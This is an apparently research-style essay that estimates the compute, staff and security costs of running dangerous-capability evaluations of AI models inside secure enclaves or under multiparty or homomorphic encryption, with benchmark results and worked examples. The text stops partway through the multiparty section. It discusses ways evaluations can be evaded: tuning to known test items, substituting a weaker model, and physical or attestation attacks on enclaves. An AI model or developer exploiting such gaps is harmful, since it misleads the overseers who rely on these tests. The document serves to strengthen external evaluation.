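# What it would cost to run a full dangerous-capability evaluation suite under secure computation

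## What is being priced, and how the cost is counted

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge among the things to test for, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. Some tests are written questions, for instance about a virology lab protocol. Others have the model work as an agent, issuing commands and receiving the results for hours, for example while trying to break into a practice computer network. A suite is the full set of tests that an evaluator runs on one model before a decision.

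Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each act on the results under a safety framework with capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the stronger security and stricter deployment controls that follow when a model reaches a threshold. Outside evaluators, including government institutes and non-profit organisations, also run tests, commonly through an online interface (API) on the developer's servers, much as paying customers do. The servers receive every prompt in readable form.

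Exposing the questions to the developer can spoil a test. A question that ends up in training data no longer measures what a model can work out for itself, and a developer who knows how answers are scored can tune a model to the score. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test and weakened the emission controls at all other times. Questions about weapons or cyber attacks may also be dangerous in themselves. A developer can promise not to log prompts, but the evaluator cannot check. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

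Developers also need to keep their models' weights secret. Weights are the billions of learned numbers that make up a model. They are expensive to produce but easy to copy, and anyone who steals them has the model. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. Among other things, the evaluator needs assurance about which version of the model answered the questions, because a developer could submit one version for testing and release another.

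Secure computation is a family of techniques for running a program on data that the machine's operator cannot read. It could keep the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, but it would cost more than a clear-text run, which is the same evaluation without this protection. How much more depends heavily on the technique.

### What each technique hides, and from whom

An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the evaluator sends its prompts and the developer sends its weights to one enclave over encrypted connections. The processor computes on both in unencrypted form but encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so the machine's operator sees only ciphertext. Through attestation, the two sides can check what is running inside. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each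 chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them and uses it to sign a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software it has loaded. Each side compares the hash with the one it expects, ideally after rebuilding the software from public source code, and releases its data only if the two match.

Both sides still have to trust the chip manufacturer. Trask and colleagues say that the manufacturer and cloud operator would have to collude to break the scheme, provided that the chip's secrets do not leak and the software has no vulnerabilities. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* adds the risk of side channels, through which an attacker who cannot read the memory may still learn something from the order and frequency with which a program uses it. In practice, the scheme has also required more trust than its design calls for. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny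 of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe an early trial between the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that used the small model GPT-2 and an open biology dataset as public stand-ins for the two sides' secrets. Trask and colleagues' own pilot used real secrets from both sides, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a closed set of hazard prompts. However, Google's own service verified the attestation report, and the evaluator knowingly accepted that some of Google's inference code would stay closed to inspection.

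Multiparty computation (MPC) needs no special chip. Two or more parties split each secret number into random-looking shares and compute on the shares, exchanging messages as they go. In the two-party form described in *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), the shares add up to the secret modulo a fixed number. With a modulus of 20, the secret 7 might become 15 and 12, since 27 leaves a remainder of 7, and either share alone is compatible with any secret. To add two secrets, each party adds its own shares and sends nothing. Multiplication requires an exchange of messages and a supply of matched random numbers, and the nonlinear functions inside a language model require more of both. In the offline phase, which can run before anyone knows the inputs, the parties mainly prepare these random numbers. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026)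 describes a client that holds the prompt and a server that holds the weights, neither of which learns more than its own input and output. In an evaluation, the client would be the evaluator and the server the developer. If the two hand the work to outside servers, they must trust those servers not to pool their shares. Many protocols also assume that every party follows the rules, and protocols without that assumption need more computation and communication.

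Under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the evaluator encrypts its prompts with a key it never shares. The developer's server computes on the ciphertext and sends back an encrypted answer. The defining property of FHE, as stated in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is that computing a function f on the encryption of a message m yields a ciphertext that decrypts to f(m). The server can only add and multiply, so it must approximate every other function with polynomials. Each operation also adds a little noise, which the server must periodically clear with a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping. The secrecy of the prompts depends only on the encryption, so the evaluator need not trust the developer's hardware or software to protect them. The server can still learn some information, such as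 the length of the input and the number of generated tokens in *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference.

In the usual FHE setting, the weights sit unencrypted on the developer's server. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting and does not protect the weights cryptographically. The evaluator cannot see them because they never leave the developer's premises. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) mentions a second setting with encrypted weights, which a developer would want if somebody else ran the machine. An enclave also covers that case, since it can run in a data centre that neither side trusts with its secrets. An evaluator cannot impose either cryptographic technique from outside, because the provider has to run the protocol, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out.

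A larger difference is that neither FHE nor basic MPC proves which model answered. *NanoZK* (2026) describes the danger of model substitution, in which a provider runs a cheaper model, or the right model at lower precision, and presents the output as coming from the promised model. Developers have a stronger incentive than usual to do this in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a weaker model gets a more reassuring result. Stricter MPC protocols force the developer to follow the steps but do not stop it from supplying the wrong weights at the start.

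The remedy in *NanoZK* is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The provider commits to a fingerprint of its weights, then proves for each answer that those weights produced it. The provider still sees the prompts in plaintext, so an evaluator with secret questions would need encryption as well. *Beyond Training* (2026) puts the overhead of such proofs for frontier models orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. An enclave gets closer to a practical remedy with little overhead, because the attested software can hash the weights as it loads them and report the hash with the results. The developer would still have to show that the model it later releases has the same hash. A price per token for MPC or FHE therefore covers only confidentiality, and comparing it directly with the price of an enclave understates the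 relative cost of the cryptography.

### Tokens, and how a model produces them

Language models read and write text as tokens, fragments of a few characters each. Running a model has two phases, which *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) defines. Prefill processes the input tokens together, in one pass or a few. Decoding then generates the output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) notes, a server cannot spread the decoding of one answer over many processors token by token. Speculative decoding shortens the wait but does not remove this dependence. In it, a procedure that takes little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together.

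At every decoding step the model uses intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the earlier tokens. A server stores these in a key-value cache so that it does not have to compute them again. The cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. In Li and colleagues' example, a model of the Llama 70B type with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, this comes to 320 kibibytes per token at two bytes per number, and about 40 gibibytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.

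An agent's transcript grows with every command, and the model needs the whole transcript each time. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes servers that keep the cache of the existing history and process only what the latest round added. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and in each one receives 1,000 tokens of output from its tools and writes 500 tokens of its own. A server that keeps the cache processes 150,000 tokens over the run, while one that started from scratch at every step would process about 7.6 million. Newly processed tokens (new input plus generated output) are therefore the fairer measure of the computing involved, though they somewhat understate it for very long runs, because decoding still has to read the cache at every step. Li and colleagues calculate that generating 32,000 tokens after a prompt of 128,000 moves about 1.5 petabytes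 of cached data through memory.

Servers rarely decode one answer at a time. They process many independent runs together as a batch, because the slowest part of a decoding step is often fetching the weights from memory, and one fetch can serve every run in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, for a single chip and short texts:

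time per decoding step = the larger of (size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ operations per second).

A chip that reads 3 terabytes per second and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second takes 5.3 milliseconds to fetch the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. The arithmetic for a single run takes far less time, and matches the fetch time only when the batch holds about 330 runs. Up to that point, adding runs does not lengthen the step, so latency, the wait for one result, stays the same. Throughput, the number of tokens that all runs together finish per second, rises from fewer than 200 to more than 60,000. Real servers achieve less because the formula leaves out cache reads and prefill, but their throughput still rises with batch size, so a price per token means little unless the batch size is also given.

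### From tokens to hours, dollars and kilowatt-hours

The size of a suite is a sum over its tests:

tokens = Σ (items × attempts × tokens per attempt).

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators repeat each item to get a stable score, and the token count includes every attempt. A test of 200 questions with 5 attempts each and 2,000 tokens per attempt uses 2 million tokens.

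How long the suite takes depends on two quantities, and the larger one governs:

duration = the larger of (tokens ÷ total throughput) and (generated tokens in the longest run × time per decoding step).

More machines raise total throughput, which shrinks the first quantity. They don't lower the second, the floor set by the longest run, because a single run has to produce its tokens in order. Any time an agent spends waiting for its tools is additional.

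The bill has four parts:

money = machine time × hourly rate + gigabytes sent × price per gigabyte + storage + staff and setup.

Machine time includes every machine that takes part. Under MPC, that means all the parties' computers, during both the offline phase and the run itself. Huang and colleagues stress that someone who measures only the wait for an answer can miss the offline phase, but that its money and energy costs "cannot be hidden at all". Their estimates, based on Amazon's cloud prices, use about $0.001 per second for a machine with one graphics processor (GPU) and $0.02 per gigabyte sent over a fast link, plus a charge for the network port.

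Unlike the other costs, staff and setup costs hardly grow with the number of tokens. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead, had become the main bottleneck for evaluations in enclaves. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* notes that MPC and FHE have another fixed cost, because cryptographers have to tailor a protocol to the task. For a small suite, these fixed costs can exceed all the others combined.

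Energy follows the same pattern as machine time and traffic:

energy = power × time, added up over all machines, + gigabytes sent × energy per gigabyte.

Huang and colleagues use 250 watts for a GPU under heavy load, 50 under light load and 6 when idle, and they find that MPC can waste a good part of its energy while processors wait for messages. For network energy, they use a figure of about 850 joules per gigabyte from earlier work. They leave it out of their charts because the service provider does not pay for it directly, but a count of all the energy a suite consumes has to include it. Sending one terabyte costs $20 and, at that rate, uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth a few cents, so heavy traffic affects the budget much more than the energy total.

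In a small example of how the formulas work, an evaluator asks 100 questions once each, and every answer is 1,000 generated tokens long. The questions are short enough to leave out of the token count. Each machine handles one question at a time, takes 1 second per token, rents for $2 an hour and draws 250 watts.

| Machines | Duration | Machine time | Rental cost | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8 hours | 27.8 hours | $56 | 6.9 kWh |
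| 10 | 2.8 hours | 27.8 hours | $56 | 6.9 kWh |
| 100 | 16.7 minutes | 27.8 hours | $56 | 6.9 kWh |

The suite has 100,000 tokens, and at 1 second each they take 100,000 seconds of machine time, however the evaluator divides them among machines. With 100 machines, all the answers run at once and finish in 1,000 seconds, the time one answer takes, so adding more machines would not shorten the run.

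Batching reduces the cost as well as the running time. If a single machine could decode all 100 answers together and still take 1 second per step, the suite would again take 1,000 seconds, but the evaluator would rent only one machine and pay 56 cents. Neither batching nor adding machines would lower the minimum running time. An agent run that generates a million tokens at 1 second per token takes eleven and a half days on any number of machines.

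## The case for enclaves: a few percent more than a clear-text run

An enclave computes on unencrypted data, so it can use the same kind of chip as a clear-text run, and batching and the key-value cache still work. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 percent, small enough that legal agreements and code review remain the main bottleneck.

### The pilots so far

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the open-source software PySyft, ran the first pilot in 2024, the GPT-2 trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the set-up. The team rented an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU with enclave support, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and gave the model five rows of the biology dataset. With everyone on one call, the two organisations needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the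 evaluation. Computing took 71 seconds of this, including moving the data in and the results out. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the run. Five questions to a model from 2019 are a poor guide to throughput, and the team presented the result as a baseline for procedure rather than computing.

The next pilots used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model with commercial value. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that two outside organisations, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, had taken part. AVERI, a non-profit AI auditing institute, used prompts from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to try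 to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The model ran in Google's cloud on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

These pilots showed that two organisations with real secrets would accept the arrangement, but they did not test the claim about overhead. Trask and colleagues took the figure of under 5 percent from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and published no timings of their own. The report on the 2024 pilot also cites the figure without measuring it. The evidence on overhead therefore has to come from separate benchmarks.

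### Where the overhead comes from

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is the most detailed of these benchmarks. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing a low overhead, but they report their bad results as fully as their good ones. On NVIDIA's B200, a newer GPU than the H100, they found that arithmetic inside the GPU ran at almost full speed in confidential mode (the setting that turns the enclave on). The delays occurred in the connections between chips.

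One such connection links the GPU to the computer's main processor. All data crossing it must be encrypted on one side and decrypted on the other, which limited large transfers to about 10 gigabytes per second. In a separate comparison, the speed of transfers to the GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. The slowdown matters mainly when the model loads, because the weights and the cache stay in GPU memory afterwards. Loading a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each onto eight GPUs sends 125 gigabytes through each connection. That takes between 13 and 36 seconds at the measured speeds, a trivial delay if the evaluator loads the model once and runs it for days.

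The main processor also sends the GPU commands, typically hundreds for each decoding step. Confidential mode encrypts this channel too, which raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The resulting delay is easy to estimate:

added time per decoding step = commands per step × about 12 microseconds.

In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters decoded 8 runs at a time and needed about 185 commands per step. The formula predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, which lengthened the step from 4.51 to 6.79. The delay occurs once per step, however many runs share the step, so a larger batch reduces the delay per run. Software can also remove most of the delay by recording the sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command, a feature that NVIDIA calls CUDA graphs. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per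 step, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands individually, but only 1.04 times as long when it replayed a recording. The 12 microseconds per command is a minimum, and Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs in one enclave.

When several GPUs share a large model, they usually exchange partial results at every layer, and confidential mode encrypts these exchanges as well. Direct transfers between GPUs slowed by 11 to 18 percent, and the delay on a small message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. A larger batch does not reduce this overhead in the same way, since more runs mean more data to exchange. The overhead depends on the share of time the system spends on exchanges, which is high while it processes a prompt and low while it generates a long answer.

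The largest losses came from serving software that nobody had adapted to enclaves. It normally copies each new token to the main processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid removed the wait by moving the copying to a separate worker thread, a change that the standard serving programs did not yet include.

### What the benchmarks measured

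For each comparison, Asad and Grunseid ran the same model on the same machine and changed only whether confidential mode was on. Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, with 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 runs at a time. Throughput fell by 1.5 percent on four GPUs and by about 3 percent on eight. The loss was much larger, 34 to 39 percent, for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with unadapted software. With adapted software, a 72-billion-parameter model on a single GPU lost a median of 1.2 percent across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5 percent in the worst.

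When the loss of throughput is large, these percentages understate the increase in the bill. A machine that loses 39 percent of its throughput needs 64 percent more time to produce the same number of tokens. For losses of a few percent, the two figures are nearly equal.

Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode does not affect energy use, because it never raised the GPU's power draw. Their data support this for a well-configured system. In a test with a 120-billion-parameter model, energy per token stayed within 3 percent of the clear-text figure. With the unadapted software, however, each token took about 29 percent more GPU energy. Power fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was often idle, but output fell further.

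Results on older hardware are less favourable. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, used the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot. TDX is the Intel technology that turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. Their two models had 12 to 21 percent higher throughput without confidential mode, depending on the model and the load, so the same work in an enclave would take that much more machine time. They recommend reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity. In confidential mode, the larger model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

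It is not clear why these figures are so much higher than the best ones on the B200, and Wang and colleagues did not trace the delays to particular components. In one of their two experiments, the answers were very short and the models spent around nine-tenths of the time producing the first token, which is unfavourable to enclaves. But the gap was about as large in the other experiment, where requests could take around a minute. Unadapted software is a plausible cause, though nobody has tested that explanation on this set-up.

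*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Murcia and IBM Research, reports the largest gap. One H100 served three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters but had room for only one at a time, so the machine kept unloading one and loading another. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode. Almost all of the difference came from loading models over the slow encrypted connection. Once a model was loaded, it processed requests at about the same rate in both modes.

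*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test closer in scale to a frontier evaluation. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs using enclave software from Tinfoil, which published the article. Ordinary serving took 6.7 percent longer in confidential mode. With a tool attached that records the model's internal activity, the slowdown rose to about 33 percent, because the tool cannot work with CUDA graphs and the processor has to send every command individually.

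The table converts all these results into extra machine time for the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | GPUs | Conditions | Extra machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | 229B model, 2,048-token answers, adapted software | about 2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | The same | 3–4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | The same, but 256-token answers | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | 8B model, unadapted software | 52–64% |
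| McCann-Sayles and Verma | 8 H200 | 744B model, ordinary serving | 7% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | 8 H200 | 744B model, internal activity recorded | 33% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7B and 30B models | 12–21% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7B to 8B models, repeatedly swapped | 45–70% |

### Which of these conditions resemble an evaluation

An evaluator normally tests one model at a time and loads it once, so the 45 to 70 percent overhead from model swapping hardly applies. The answers aren't needed immediately, so the evaluator can run questions in large batches. Written questions with long reasoned answers are close to the main B200 test, where the overhead was 2 to 4 percent. Multiple-choice questions with short answers are closer to the 17 percent case, but they use so few tokens that the higher overhead hardly affects the total.

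The overhead for agent tests is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a benchmark of an agent run in an enclave. The agent in the earlier example, which reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 at each step, is close to a B200 test with 1,024 tokens in and 512 out, which took 11 percent more machine time. But agents also work with long transcripts, and Asad and Grunseid found no measurable overhead for prompts of 32,000 tokens with answers of 2,048.

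Agents also pause while their tools run, and a server may then move an idle agent's cache out of GPU memory to make room for others. Reloading the 40-gibibyte cache from the earlier Llama example over one encrypted connection takes about 4 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, compared with less than 1 second without encryption. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping the cache on the GPU throughout, which avoids the delay but limits how many agents can share a machine.

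Some evaluators want to look inside the model as well as read its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave design for this, with controls on what leaves the enclave and a standard interface for the signals an evaluator may analyse. With current tools, these tests would fall in the 33 percent row. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect part of that overhead to disappear if the recording tool turns off CUDA graphs only for the layers under study.

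For a suite of questions and agent tasks on adapted software, 3 to 11 percent is therefore a reasonable planning range for the overhead, and 20 percent is a cautious figure for a system that nobody has tuned carefully. An evaluator can detect much higher overhead before the real run by timing a few hundred public questions with and without the enclave.

### Does it work at frontier scale?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) said that confidential evaluations would need "significant efficiency improvements" before they were viable for frontier models, referring to the 2024 pilot with GPT-2. Since then, the B200 and GLM-5.1 results have shown single-digit overheads on models of hundreds of billions of parameters. Brundage and several of his co-authors also co-wrote the later paper on the Gemini pilots, which describes computing overhead as no longer the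 main bottleneck. The efficiency objection is therefore much weaker than it was in January, but the engineering is less settled. Beers and Toner expected in 2025 that the largest models would need a lot of engineering work, and Trask and colleagues still list clusters of many machines as the next milestone.

Confidential mode makes it difficult to run one model across several machines. Data normally travels straight from a GPU to the network card and on to a GPU in another machine. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this route, so the data has to pass through the main processor at both ends and over the slow encrypted connection. They did not measure the resulting delay. TDISP, a coming hardware standard, would bring network cards inside the protected boundary and could restore the direct route, but their system did not yet support it. The 2024 pilot team also warns that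 the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal proprietary details of the model.

An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty because the runs in a suite are independent of each other. If a copy of the model fits on one machine, adding machines speeds up the suite without any traffic between them. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each with more than 400 gigabytes left for the cache. The multi-machine problem remains for models too large for one machine, and for developers whose serving software only works across several. Some developers also use one group of machines for prefill and another for decoding. Giving up this arrangement in an enclave could make the evaluation less efficient than a clear-text run, on top of the overheads in the table.

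Agent tests also need somewhere to run the agent's commands, such as a practice network of vulnerable computers. The pilots did not address this. If the practice network is secret, it has to run in an enclave too, and the two sides have to agree on what may pass between it and the model. Ordinary processors can run the network, so the extra computing is probably small, but there is more code to review.

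### Trust in the hardware, and the cost of hardening it

The overhead figures rest on the assumption that the enclave keeps its contents secret. Asad and Grunseid explicitly leave security out of their study, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a standard protection, switched off.

Researchers have published attacks on several generations of enclave hardware, including some by people with physical access to the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, lists the main dangers. An attacker at the machine might read data from the memory chips. Someone might tamper with a component before it reaches the data centre. If the keys behind attestation leak, an attacker can forge the signed report that both sides rely on. Older enclave software with a known flaw is also a risk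 while the key server still accepts it.

Physical attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the machine's host may be the party from which the data is being hidden. A successful physical attack would let the host read the data without any help from the chip manufacturer. In the Gemini pilots, Google hosted the machine, and the evaluators were hiding their questions from Google. If the evaluator hosts the machine instead, a physical attack could expose the developer's weights.

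The usual reply is to put the machine in a guarded room, or one that both sides control jointly, so that neither can open it unobserved. Brundage and colleagues discuss related arrangements, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises under controlled conditions, but do not estimate what they would cost. That would depend mainly on how long the machine needs guarding. At an assumed $50 an hour each, two guards around the clock would cost about $17,000 a week. The room, tamper-evident seals and an inspection of the hardware on arrival would cost extra. Guarding would add little to the cost of a suite that takes a few days, but could add several hundred thousand dollars if the suite takes months.

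Models that could do serious damage if stolen may need protection beyond guards. The white paper cites a RAND report recommending that owners of such models keep a team of experts searching for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights. Five specialists at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. A developer would probably want such a team anyway to protect the model in normal use, so only a small part of this cost should be attributed to any one evaluation.

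### Staff and setup

Most of the staff work is making sure that the software in the enclave will not leak anything. In the PySyft procedure, each side first uploads a mock version of its model or test, and the other side writes its code against the mock. Both then submit their real code, and the enclave runs nothing until both sides approve. If a developer wants to hide part of its code, the enclave can restrict the hidden part to a list of approved functions that cannot send data out. This did not fully work for Gemini, because Google's serving code relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them was too large an engineering job for the pilot.

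Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe other work that an enclave requires. Every party should be able to audit the enclave's source code, and someone has to set up a build process that gives each of them an identical copy of the finished program. The developer needs a key server that releases the key to the weights only to an approved enclave. Someone must keep the list of approved enclaves up to date and remove versions found to be flawed. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff, and several years of funding from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

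No organisation has published what this cost, and the only timed step is the half-hour call in 2024. The estimate below therefore uses assumed workloads, priced at $6,000 per person-week (about $300,000 a year including overheads). The first column is for two organisations working together on this for the first time. The second assumes they return with a new model and reuse their contract and most of their code.

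| Work | First evaluation, person-weeks | Repeat, person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal agreement | 5–15 | 1–2 |
| Adapting the serving and test code | 20–60 | 1–3 |
| Building the enclave software and key server | 15–45 | 1–2 |
| Code review and approval | 10–30 | 2–3 |
| Total | 50–150 | 5–10 |
| Cost | $300,000–900,000 | $30,000–60,000 |

Brundage and colleagues offer a rough check on these figures. They "loosely estimate" that a basic outside audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Both estimates cover a whole investigation, including interviews and document review. Preparing a first enclave evaluation could cost as much as an entire basic audit, and a repeat would add around a tenth of that.

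At these prices, the computing overhead is a minor expense for all but the largest suites. With 3 percent overhead, a suite would have to cost $10 million in clear text before the extra machine time cost as much as a first setup, even at the low estimate of $300,000. For a repeat at $30,000, the suite would have to cost $1 million.

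## The case for multiparty computation: no trusted chip, paid for in network traffic

An enclave costs little to run, but both sides have to trust the chip, and someone may have to guard the machine. MPC avoids both problems. The developer and the evaluator each run their own computers, and a developer who takes its server apart finds only its own weights and random-looking shares of the evaluator's prompts. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* makes the general point that a protocol built to withstand dishonest parties also withstands side-channel attacks on those parties' servers. In the strictest versions of MPC, each party needs to trust only itself.

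MPC is slow, but an evaluator can tolerate the delay better than most users. Much of the research on private inference aims to shorten the wait for a single answer. An evaluator with a fixed list of questions can leave the computers running for days, and can run the offline phase while the contract is still being negotiated.

MPC requires the two sides to keep their machines under separate control, so the evaluator needs GPUs on its premises or in a private cloud. The developer cannot use its normal serving software because engineers have to rebuild the model inside an MPC framework. Both parties also have to know which program they are running together. *DegreeSpar* (2026), a method for speeding up secure inference, makes the usual assumption that both know the model's architecture. MPC hides the values of the weights but not the number or width of the layers, so a developer that keeps such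 details secret would have to disclose them to the evaluator, presumably under a confidentiality agreement.

### What a transformer layer costs two parties

A large language model is a stack of similar transformer layers. In each layer, an attention step combines information from each token with information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both steps mostly multiply large matrices, with a few other functions in between.

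MPC works on whole numbers, so the parties first have to convert the model's fractions. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) is the first complete system for running transformers with function secret sharing, a technique explained below. It multiplies each fraction by 4,096, rounds the result down and, for most models, stores it in about 50 bits.

Additions then need no messages. To multiply two secret numbers x and y, the parties use a Beaver triple from the offline phase, which consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. They reveal the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. These look random, because a and b are random, and with them each party can compute its share of

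xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

With the modulus of 20 used earlier, let x be 7, y be 2, a be 4 and b be 9. The product of a and b is 36, so c is 16 modulo 20. The parties reveal d = 3 and e = 13 (−7 modulo 20). The right-hand side is 16 + 27 + 52 + 39 = 134, which is 14 modulo 20, the product of x and y.

The same identity holds for whole matrices, which keeps the traffic far below the amount of arithmetic. In a model of Llama2-7B's width, multiplying the numbers for 128 tokens by a square weight matrix takes about 2.1 billion multiplications. The parties reveal only the two masked matrices, which together have about 17 million entries.

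After every multiplication, the result is 4,096 times too large, so the parties have to drop its lowest 12 bits. Neither party can do this exactly using only its own share, because the correct result depends on a carry between the two shares. CrypTen, an older MPC framework from Meta, lets each party drop the bits locally. Gupta and colleagues point out that later work found this shortcut insecure, and they replace it with a secure protocol that uses more resources.

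Comparisons are harder, because whether a secret number is positive depends on its top bit, which neither party can work out from one share. Attention needs many comparisons, because each token's scores for the other tokens pass through softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to one. To compute softmax for 128 scores, the parties find the largest in a seven-round knockout tournament, subtract it from every score, take exponentials and divide each by their sum.

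The exponential can't be computed exactly with only additions and multiplications, so Sigma looks it up in a table. A single table for 16-bit inputs would need 65,536 entries, and a secret lookup has to process all of them. Sigma splits the input into an upper and a lower half, looks up each in a table of 256 entries and multiplies the two results, since the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. This cuts the computation about a hundredfold.

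The feed-forward network applies an activation function, a smooth curve that is close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input for positive ones. Sigma computes it with one comparison and a small correction from another table.

Each of these functions takes few resources to compute once, but one pass of Llama2-7B over 128 tokens includes about 45 million activations, 131,072 softmaxes and 8,192 reciprocal square roots (which keep the numbers in a stable range). In Sigma's version for ordinary processors, each activation needs 58 bytes of messages and 1.46 kilobytes of key material. The activations alone therefore require 2.6 gigabytes of messages and about 66 gigabytes of keys per pass.

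Faster protocols have moved the bottleneck in large models towards matrix multiplication. In Sigma's GPU version, the nonlinear functions (activations, softmaxes and normalisation) take about half the online time for BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters, but only 5.2 of 23.1 seconds for Llama2-7B. Most of the remaining time goes to matrix multiplication and the rounding after it, so better protocols for the nonlinear functions will save less and less on large models.

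An evaluator also needs to know that the conversion has not made the model less capable. In published results, Llama2-7B lost little accuracy on a next-word prediction test, scoring 69.92 percent under Sigma compared with 70.17 percent in ordinary arithmetic. But the model predicts only a single word in that test, and small errors could add up over an answer of several thousand tokens.

### Messages during the run or keys beforehand

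Protocols differ mainly in how they handle comparisons and other nonlinear functions. With share conversion, the parties turn shares that add up to a number into separate shares of each of its bits. They then use logic gates to compute the carries up to the top bit, and convert the result back. Each step that combines two secret bits requires another exchange of messages. The offline phase is modest, but the run requires a lot of traffic and waiting.

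Function secret sharing moves most of this work to the offline phase. For each number x that will pass through a function g, a dealer (a third party that prepares the random material) picks a random mask r and splits a version of g shifted by r into two keys, one for each party. During the run, the parties reveal x + r, which gives away nothing about x. Each party applies its key to x + r without sending any messages, and the two outputs are shares of g(x).

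Gupta and colleagues compared CrypTen and Sigma on a fast local network, excluding the offline phase. For one pass of BERT-Base over 128 tokens, CrypTen took 21.6 seconds and 8.34 gigabytes of traffic, while Sigma took 1.72 seconds and 0.99 gigabytes.

The drawback is that the parties can use each key only once. If they masked two secret numbers with the same key, anyone who saw both masked values could subtract one from the other and learn the difference between the secret numbers. Every activation in every pass therefore needs fresh key material, which somebody has to make, send and store.

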